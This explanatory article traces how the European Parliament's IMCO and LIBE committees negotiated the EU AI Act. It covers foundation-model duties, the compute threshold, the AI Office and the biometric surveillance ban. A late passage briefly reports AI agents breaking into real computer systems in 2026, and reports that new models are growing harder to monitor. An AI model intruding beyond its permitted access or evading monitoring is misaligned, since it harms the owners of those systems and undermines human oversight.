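# The European Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees and the negotiation of the EU AI Act

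## The two committees, the June 2023 position and the timetable of the talks

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others and puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member-state governments, reached a deal on it on 8 December 2023.

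Two committees led Parliament's work on the AI Act. Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) deals with product rules, while Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) deals with policing and data protection. Three disputes continued throughout their talks with the Council. The first was about foundation models, Parliament's term for models such as GPT-4 that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The second was about identifying people by their faces in public places. The third was about which AI systems count as high-risk and what an organisation must do before it uses one.

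### How the EU makes a law

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard process for making laws. The Commission proposes a text, and then Parliament, which is directly elected, and the Council each work out their own amendments. The two have equal power, and the text becomes law only once both have adopted the same wording.

A committee does most of Parliament's work on a bill. It appoints one of its members as rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's text and later negotiates on Parliament's behalf. Members sit in political groups rather than by country, and the other groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the bill for their group and negotiate compromises with the rapporteur. The rapporteur therefore has to reach agreement within Parliament before negotiating with the governments.

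The negotiations take place in trilogues, closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission, with the Commission as mediator. The EU treaties do not provide for these meetings, but Parliament regulates its own part in them. Under its rules of procedure at the time (European Parliament, 2023), the rapporteur leads the negotiating team, the committee chair presides over it, and any political group may send its shadow rapporteur. The team must receive the papers at least 48 hours ahead (24 in urgent cases), and the chair and rapporteur report back to the committee after every trilogue. The working document usually has four columns, one for each institution's text and one for the compromise.

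Any agreement reached in the talks is provisional. The committee votes once on the whole text, and then the full Parliament does the same, unless a political group or enough members persuade the chamber to vote on amendments instead. Most members therefore vote yes or no on a text that a small team negotiated.

### What the Commission proposed

The proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk that their use creates. Madiega (2021), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, described four levels:

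- Unacceptable risk, which the law would ban. The list covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in public places (matching faces or other bodily traits on live footage).
- High risk, which the law would allow on conditions. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, would first have to meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. This level took in safety components of products such as cars and medical devices, plus systems for eight areas in an annex, among them hiring, education and law enforcement.
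- Limited risk, such as chatbots and deepfakes, where people would have a right to know what they were dealing with.
- Minimal risk, which is everything else, with no new duties.

Most AI systems fall into the lowest of the four risk levels. Kai Zenner, who advises Axel Voss, one of the shadow rapporteurs, estimates in *The AI Act and the EU’s digital competitiveness* that less than 1% of systems are banned and between 5% and 15% are high-risk. These figures are rough because they come from a slide deck that gives no method. The final Act kept the four levels and added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, roughly what Parliament had called foundation models.

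The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. It narrowed the definition of AI, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and excluded defence and national security from the law, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the European Parliament's page tracking the bill. It also added a filter so that systems unlikely to cause serious harm would not be classed as high-risk.

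### Why two committees shared the file

The Commission drafted the AI Act as product-safety law, which is IMCO's responsibility. It borrowed the CE-marking scheme used for toys, lifts and medical devices, under which a manufacturer may sell a product across the single market once it has been checked against common requirements. But the bill also set out when police may use biometric identification in public, and its annex of high-risk uses covered law enforcement, border control and the courts, all of which are LIBE's responsibility. The bill's legal basis also covered both committees' areas, with Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union for the single market and Article 16 for the protection of personal data.

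Zenner points to a difficulty in this construction. Ordinary product laws protect health and safety, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and the people who run the CE-mark scheme have little experience with those rights, least of all in writing technical standards for them. It is fairly clear how to test whether a lift is safe, but less clear how to test whether a recruitment system respects the right to non-discrimination. A committee that knew only about product safety or only about fundamental rights would have been badly placed to write rules covering both.

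Parliament first gave the provisional lead to IMCO alone, with the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei as rapporteur, and other committees objected. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that the dispute was still keeping Parliament from starting its work in mid-October 2021. The leaders of the political groups ended the dispute on 1 December, after seven months, by splitting the lead between IMCO and LIBE, Table.Media wrote the next day. A year later, Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) used the delay as a leading example. In late 2025 the committees disagreed again, this time over who should handle the amendments to the Act, and Parliament again confirmed IMCO and LIBE together, according to Bertuzzi's *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* (2025).

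The 2021 arrangement was the joint committee procedure, then Rule 58 of Parliament's rules. The group leaders may use it only if a subject belongs inseparably to several committees and is of major importance. The committees' rapporteurs write a single draft, both chairs preside, and all the members vote together. Neither committee can exercise the rights of a lead committee alone, so IMCO could not have opened talks, or approved their result, without LIBE. In the joint vote, the larger committee could in principle outvote a majority of the smaller one.

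Five other committees had smaller roles. Legal Affairs, Industry and Culture were "associated" committees under Rule 57, which requires the lead committee to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote on subjects for which the associated committee has exclusive responsibility. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that Legal Affairs had exclusive responsibility for transparency and human oversight. Environment and Transport could only give opinions.

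Benifei, of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), stayed on as co-rapporteur for IMCO. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew, joined him for LIBE. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), from the European Parliament's press office, quotes similar statements the two made before the first joint meeting on 25 January 2022. Benifei wanted to protect citizens while helping small firms, and Tudorache wanted to balance fundamental rights against competitiveness. S&D and Renew each named one shadow rapporteur, and the other groups named two each.

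### From 3,000 amendments to a vote

The co-rapporteurs published their single draft on 20 April 2022, and the other members had until 1 June to propose amendments. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) counted more than 3,300 amendments, while Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* put the number at about 3,000.

Both figures may be right. Parltrack's database record *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows members' amendments to the opening lines of the bill numbered from 310 upwards. If the first 309 numbers belonged to the co-rapporteurs' draft, the higher figure includes that draft and the lower one leaves it out. This is an inference from the numbering, but it fits both figures. The database lists 491 amendments for Voss alone.

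The political groups took until spring 2023 to turn the amendments into a text that most of them could support. The co-rapporteurs had planned a committee vote for 26 April and a plenary vote for 31 May, but both were delayed by about two weeks. The technology was changing during the negotiations, and in the last weeks the groups were still adding provisions on foundation models, which the Commission's proposal had not covered.

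IMCO and LIBE voted on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining:

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP), centre-right | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D, centre-left | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew, liberal | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID), far right | 4 | 0 | 5 |
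| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Members outside any group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

In its announcement *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press office gave the count as 84 votes in favour, and some news reports repeated that number. The roll call is better evidence because it names every voter, and the names of those in favour add up to 83.

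The Left was the only group with no votes in favour, and both of its shadow rapporteurs voted no. Every other shadow rapporteur who took part voted yes, including those from ECR and ID, whose groups split. The large majority did not mean that members agreed on every point. The EPP supported the text as a whole but opposed its ban on biometric identification, on which the committees voted separately. One of the two EPP members who voted no, Arba Kokalari, later became a co-rapporteur for the 2026 law that amended the Act.

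### The position of June 2023

The full Parliament adopted the amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

This position became the mandate for the talks. It aligned the definition of AI with the OECD's. It would ban real-time remote biometric identification in public places and nearly all "post" identification, which works on recordings. It would also ban predictive policing, sorting people biometrically by sensitive traits, scraping facial images to build databases, and emotion recognition by police and border guards and in workplaces and schools. A system in one of the annex's areas would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, but the position added to the annex systems for influencing voters and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. Deployers, the organisations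 that use a high-risk system in their work, would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights. Providers of foundation models would have their own duties, with extra transparency rules for generative AI. People would gain a right to complain and to receive explanations, researchers and open-source developers would gain exemptions, and a new AI Office would help national authorities apply the law.

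Parliament's rules allow a committee to open negotiations based on its own report unless members demand a plenary vote. The AI Act took the longer route, through a plenary vote. Tudorache asked the chamber for "a powerful mandate" before the vote, and straight afterwards he asked it to send the bill back to the committees for negotiation. "In fact, we start tonight," he added, according to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023). Sending the bill back kept Parliament's first reading open, so that a deal with the Council could still become law at that stage.

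### Five trilogues and a deadline

The European Parliament (2024) lists five political trilogues: 14 June, 18 July, 2–3 October, 24 October and 6–8 December 2023. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024) also mentions a September meeting, which looks like a mistake. When Benifei briefed IMCO on 19 September, Agence Europe reported that only two trilogues had taken place and that the next was due on 2 October.

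The first of the five meetings was largely ceremonial. A week later, Benifei still described 18 July as the start of the political negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*. By 18 July, Spain had taken over the Council presidency and was negotiating for the governments. In early October the two sides agreed on the requirements for high-risk systems. After meeting on 24 October, they left six weeks before the next round, which they hoped would be the last.

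They were in a hurry because Parliament faced elections in June 2024. "We cannot afford to start from scratch in 2024", Tudorache told Agence Europe in May 2023 (*MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*), and he wanted a deal by the end of 2023. An election would not have forced Parliament to start again, because its rules allowed it to ask for a fresh referral of the proposal but did not require it to. Still, a new Parliament would have had new members and a new balance between the groups, and the majority of June 2023 might not have held. The negotiators also had to reach a deal well before the election, because lawyers and translators needed months to turn it into a final text in all the EU's languages.

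The last round opened on 6 December and broke off the next day after 22 hours. At that point, one participant told Table.Media that no open issues remained, and another flatly denied it (*Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time*, 2023). The negotiators reached agreement late on 8 December. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that night that the talks had lasted 37 hours (Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*), while Eunews reported 36. More than 40 hours passed between the opening and the agreement, so both figures must leave out most of the break. The one-hour difference between them is probably due to different ways of counting.

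Approval took another five months. The member states' ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. IMCO and LIBE approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. Opposition had hardly changed since May 2023, although 16 fewer members voted. The full Parliament approved the agreement on 13 March, before the lawyers had finished checking the wording, and planned to correct the text before its term ended. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

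The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans were to apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose AI models after 12 months, and those for high-risk systems after 24 or 36 months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, later delayed part of this schedule.

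## Rules for foundation models and generative AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use. This works for a medical scanner but not for a large language model, which can both screen job applications and write poems. Under the proposal, the developer of such a model would have had almost no duties, while a small company that built a recruitment tool on it would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, including those on training data the company had never seen.

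The Council closed part of this gap in its December 2022 position. Providers of general-purpose AI systems that others might put to high-risk uses would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission specified in a later act how to adapt them. A provider could have avoided these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted that position. Benifei and Tudorache were still working on Parliament's text and had time to react. In February 2023 they proposed adding to the high-risk list any system that writes human-sounding text without human oversight. Centre-right members objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. In March the co-rapporteurs turned instead to separate duties for the companies that develop the models, and these became Article 28b of the June position.

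### What Article 28b required

Article 28b, which the European Parliament adopted as Amendment 399, covered every foundation model, whatever its size and whether its provider sold it alone, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence. The position exempted open-source developers from other parts of the law, but not from this one. Before releasing a model, the provider had seven duties:

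- Risk mitigation. The provider had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks that it could not remove.
- Data governance. It could use only datasets whose sources it had examined for suitability and possible bias.
- Model evaluation. The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider had to check this through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts.
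- Energy. The provider had to follow standards for reducing energy use and waste, and design the model so that operators could measure its consumption. The duty to follow the standards would begin only once they existed.
- Documentation. Companies building on the model had to receive enough technical information and clear instructions to meet their own duties. The provider had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.
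- Quality management. The provider needed an internal system for ensuring and documenting compliance, though it had some freedom to experiment with how.
- Registration. It had to enter the model in a public EU database.

Interpretability and corrigibility are unusual requirements in a product law. Interpretability is how well people can work out why a model produces a given output. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, means that people can correct a system or switch it off without the system resisting. In 2023, researchers had no agreed way to measure either. The article required providers only to achieve "appropriate" levels and to take account of the state of the art, so its practical effect would have depended heavily on later standards.

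Providers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, had three more duties. They had to make sure people knew when they were dealing with an AI system. They had to train the model with safeguards against producing illegal content, without infringing freedom of expression. And they had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The last duty would have been awkward to apply, because copyright arises automatically and developers have no complete register to check. The duties also applied to companies that turned someone else's foundation model into a generative system.

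Where a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, Parliament's text also required the model's provider to supply the information, technical access or other help the company needed to comply. A separate article would have freed small firms from unfair contract terms that a larger supplier of components for high-risk systems had imposed on them.

### How ten providers scored in June 2023

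The day after the plenary vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which tested ten companies and research groups against the draft. They found 22 requirements in Parliament's text and picked the 12 that outsiders could check from public information. Each was worth 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 48. Two researchers scored every provider separately, with fairly good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the whole team then settled the differences.

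BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest, with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). Anthropic, with 7, and the German company Aleph Alpha, with 5, scored lowest, according to Digital Watch's *New study suggests leading AI models fall short of responsible AI standards*.

Developers that released their models openly scored well on disclosing data and computing power (EleutherAI got 19 points out of 20), while those that kept their models closed scored better on deployment (Google got 11 out of 12). Most providers scored badly on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and testing, and none explained which risks it had been unable to reduce.

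Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible, since combining the best scores of OpenAI and Hugging Face would give 42 points. That seems right for the 12 requirements they tested, which were largely about disclosure. They left out several of the most demanding requirements because nobody outside the companies could assess them, so the test is much weaker evidence on whether a provider could have complied with the whole of Article 28b. Disclosure has not improved steadily since then. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a later project involving the same Stanford centre, companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also revised the criteria.

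### The breakdown of November 2023

At the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators appeared to agree on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. This was already a considerable concession by Parliament, because its Article 28b had made no such distinction. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* describes one compromise text for writing the tiers into law, which would have let the Commission demand access to a model during an investigation. For "high-impact" models, it would have required the Commission to use red teams, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

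The agreement lasted about two weeks. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size, and Parliament's team left early because it saw nothing further to discuss. About a week later, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" as an alternative in a joint paper. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, but sanctions might follow if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

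The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications. In their view, a model that helps write advertising copy and sort asylum claims is dangerous only in the second use, so the law should regulate that use, as the 2021 proposal had done. They also feared that untested rules would hold back the few European companies trying to compete with American ones.

Parliament's negotiators replied that the company using a model often cannot fix it. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, and it has little power to make OpenAI do so. If the law put all the duties on that firm, it would be responsible for faults that only OpenAI could repair. Parliament's argument is the better one on documentation and testing duties, because the developer has the information. It is weaker for some of the other duties in Article 28b, such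 as registration, and the three governments had reason to ask what each of those would achieve.

On 1 December, Stanford CRFM published a proposal reporting that Spain and the Commission favoured two tiers while the Council remained divided. It suggested a compromise in which all providers would publish basic facts about their models and only those with a large social impact would face audits and red-teaming. It judged that most of the basic disclosures would cost little, because developers already collect the information for their own purposes. These estimates left out the cost of lawyers, and the centre could not cost the stricter tier. The centre was also not a detached observer, as *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) mentions its extensive contact with EU legislators in the months after the June test.

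The negotiators provisionally settled the rules on models during the first 22 hours of the December round, before the main dispute over police use of biometric identification. Parliament secured binding duties enforced by fines, while France, Germany and Italy secured much lighter duties for most models, exemptions for open-source developers and a role for codes of practice. Companies may show that they comply with the duties by following an approved code.

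### Company lobbying

OpenAI's lobbying is the best documented because its own paper became public. In a white paper sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, the company argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

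Parliament's June text did not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, an outcome OpenAI had wanted. The influence of the company's white paper is hard to judge, though, because others wanted the same outcome and Article 28b gave OpenAI new duties.

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, openly opposed rules on models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. In Germany, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also argued publicly for regulating applications instead of models. Both companies wanted what their governments proposed in November. This makes influence likely, especially in France, but it doesn't prove that the companies changed their governments' minds, because both governments had their own industrial reasons for wanting a domestic AI company to succeed.

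Not all European businesses agreed with Mistral. Stanford CRFM recorded that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models, while DigitalEurope, whose members include large developers, opposed the two tiers. Small firms mostly buy models rather than build them, so they stood to gain from duties on developers. The case for protecting European companies looked even weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral had talked a great deal about European independence while negotiating with an American company.

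### Articles 51 to 55 and the computing threshold

In the final Act, all providers of general-purpose AI models have duties under Article 53, and those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there under Article 54. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have further duties under Article 55.

| Subject | Article 28b (June 2023) | Articles 51–55 (final Act) |
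|---|---|---|
| Risk mitigation | All providers | Only providers of systemic-risk models |
| Evaluation | All providers, using methods such as independent expert review | Only providers of systemic-risk models, including adversarial testing |
| Interpretability and corrigibility | Among the required properties | Not among the required properties |
| Training data | Examine sources and bias; summarise copyrighted data | Describe the data in the documentation; adopt a copyright policy; summarise all training content |
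| Energy | Reduce consumption and make it measurable | Document known or estimated consumption |
| Documentation | For companies building on the model and for national authorities | For companies building on the model and, on request, for authorities |
| Quality management | Yes | No |
| Registration | All models in an EU database | No; the Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models |
| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Providers of systemic-risk models must report them |
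| Open-source models | Same duties as others | No documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |

The duty to publish a summary of training data became broader and easier to apply, because providers no longer have to separate copyrighted material from the rest. The general duty to build in safeguards against illegal content disappeared. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI moved to another part of the Act, alongside a requirement to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format.

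Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). The factor is 6 because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameter.

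Meta's published figures for two of its Llama models show where the line falls:

- With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.
- With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

Both models count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, which set the threshold at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. But only the larger model automatically falls under Article 55, which imposes duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Parliament's text would have imposed the same duties on both.

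The threshold's advantage is that a company can calculate before training begins whether a model will reach it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. But the threshold is a rough guide to danger. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold if Meta trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, and nobody would expect its risks to jump at that point. Stanford CRFM had argued for measuring impact instead, for example by the number of users or applications built on a model, but admitted that these were hard to track.

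Under the final Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and can designate a smaller model on other grounds, including its number of business users. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. At the end of 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models above the threshold, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha began in the group with lighter obligations.

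### The AI Office

Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality and management board. The office would have monitored foundation models and held regular talks with their developers, but national authorities would have done most of the enforcement. The Commission instead set up the AI Office within its own administration in early 2024, and the final Act gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

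Parliament lost the independence it had asked for but got stronger central enforcement than its own text contained. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this avoids a weakness of EU data-protection law, where some of the 27 countries' authorities have too few resources and apply the rules inconsistently. The drawback is that the institution deciding whether to fine an American AI company also conducts the EU's trade policy. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

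Staffing is the other constraint. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, 38 of them working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

### The code of practice and enforcement in late 2026

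Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral and Aleph Alpha have also signed, less than three years after they argued against binding rules. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed when Soares wrote in July 2026. A company that has not signed must show compliance another way, and Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines it can expect more requests for information.

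The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, make it withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

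Before using these powers, the European Commission prefers to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss problems informally with a provider. It has nevertheless moved quickly on the first formal step. On 20 July 2026 it adopted procedural rules for enforcement, including rules on access to models during evaluations, according to the law firm Sorainen. On 24 August it sent its first requests for information. These went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

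The requests followed a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, and legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extended in such cases.

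Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories also object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

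The Commission has also asked the two companies about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Article 28b would have let a regulator ask directly whether a model was interpretable enough. Under the final Act, the Commission has to treat interpretability as part of a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

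## The ban on biometric identification in public places

When the negotiators settled the rules on models in December 2023, they still had not agreed on when police could use facial recognition in public. The technology turns each face a camera captures into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for faces on a watchlist, and raises an alert if two are similar enough. To find one person, it has to scan everyone who walks past. If a station's cameras captured 100,000 people a day and the software wrongly matched one in 10,000 of them, it would flag ten innocent people every day.

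The two sides could agree that police should look for kidnapped children and still disagree about the law, because limiting the purpose of a search does not reduce the number of faces that the cameras scan.

### The Commission's exceptions

The 2021 proposal banned police from using live ("real-time") identification in public places unless they strictly needed it for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
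- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or prosecuting a suspect in one of the 32 kinds of offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police could start without approval and request it during or after the operation, with no fixed deadline. The exceptions applied only where national law allowed them, so a country that passed no such law would have had a complete ban. Searches of recordings ("post" identification) were classed only as high-risk and did not need separate approval for each search.

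The EU's data protection authorities called for a full ban in June 2021. In the same month, some governments asked instead for a separate law on police AI, but too few others supported them, according to *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, 2023). The Council's 2022 position widened the exceptions, adding offences outside the warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. According to the German technology site Heise, it would also have let officers identify people who refused to give their names at an identity check, and would not have counted prisons and border-control areas as public places.

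### Parliament's version

Parliament deleted all three exceptions and their approval procedure. It also deleted the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, so a supermarket or a football club could not have used live identification either. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, who defend police use and call Parliament's approach flawed, had asked why the Commission seemed to trust companies more than the police. Parliament removed that difference by applying the ban to both.

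Amendment 227 in the European Parliament's text allowed police to use biometric identification on recordings only with a court's prior approval, and only for a targeted search connected to a serious crime that had already happened. It defined serious crimes by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists areas where the EU may set common rules for criminal law, such as terrorism, human trafficking, money laundering and organised crime. Murder is not on that list, so on a literal reading police could not have searched recordings for a murderer who acted alone, although they could have searched for a money launderer.

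Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas objected instead that a suspect could escape while police waited for a judge. Their objection had merit, because Amendment 227 contained no emergency procedure.

Parliament rejected a proposed ban on automated behavioural surveillance, the use of software to monitor how people act, by 306 votes to 277 with 38 abstentions. Patrick Breyer (2023), a Pirate Party member who reported the result that day, still called the ban on live facial recognition a historic success.

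### The EPP's attempt to restore the exceptions

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reported in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that negotiators from all seven political groups had agreed to the biometric bans. Their agreement did not bind their groups. In the committees' separate vote on the ban on 11 May, Agence Europe counted 58 votes in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. The co-rapporteurs had expected a closer result. Since 29 EPP members voted on the whole text that day, much of the group's opposition to the ban probably took the form of abstentions.

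In June the EPP tabled amendments for the plenary that would have brought back live identification. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* explained that this surprised other groups, since the EPP had already obtained the exception for recordings. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the deal among the four main groups had given the EPP some freedom to table new amendments on this. The groups seem to have disagreed about how far that freedom went.

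The amendments covered the search for missing people, the prevention of terrorist attacks and the detection of criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. In the debate on 13 June, the French EPP member Geoffroy Didier accused the other groups of putting ideology before safety. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's targeted exceptions "very balanced". Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, replied that people who wanted to hide would manage to, while innocent people suffered. Tudorache said that Parliament did not want mass surveillance. Breyer warned of handing authoritarian governments "an unprecedented weapon of oppression", according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

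In the quoted remarks, none of these speakers gave figures for how often live identification had found a missing child or stopped an attack. Such figures would have been the most useful evidence, because the EPP's argument depended on benefits that only live identification could provide.

Parliament rejected all the EPP's amendments to this effect the next day. One was a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of a law, stating that the benefits to safety, particularly children's, could in extraordinary circumstances outweigh the risks. It failed by 327 votes to 233, according to Euronews (2023). The EPP had fewer than 180 members, so dozens of the votes in favour must have come from outside the group. A very large majority of the EPP still voted for the whole text, Benifei said in Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*.

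### Trading exceptions for bans

The majority in Parliament could reject the EPP's amendments, but it could not make the governments accept a full ban. By November, Parliament's negotiators were considering a trade, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, which cites Euractiv. Police would be allowed to use live identification in narrow circumstances, and in return the law would ban large-scale scraping of face images, the sorting of people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition at work and in education. How the law would treat predictive policing was still undecided.

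Under this offer, police could look for suspects only in crimes such as murder, rape, terrorism and kidnapping that carry a maximum sentence of at least five years. They would first have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge could approve an urgent use up to 48 hours afterwards.

The Council asked for considerably more in the December talks. Its text lowered the minimum sentence to four years and listed 19 kinds of offence, now including armed robbery, arson, computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods. It would have classed searches of recordings as high-risk and required notification of the authorities, without requiring a judge's approval. The German news site netzpolitik.org published the full text with Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List*.

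The Council also tried to take back some of the concessions Parliament was to receive in exchange. It would have let police sort people by race, religion or political opinion if the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. The ban on predictive policing shrank to a ban on putting someone under criminal investigation solely because of a computer's prediction, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human check.

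Parliament's team was divided over these demands. Henning, relying on Euractiv, wrote that Tudorache appeared to support them for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Socialist group. García Pérez's party was in government in Madrid and wanted Spain's presidency to end with a deal. Benifei, from the same group, opposed the demands, and the team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

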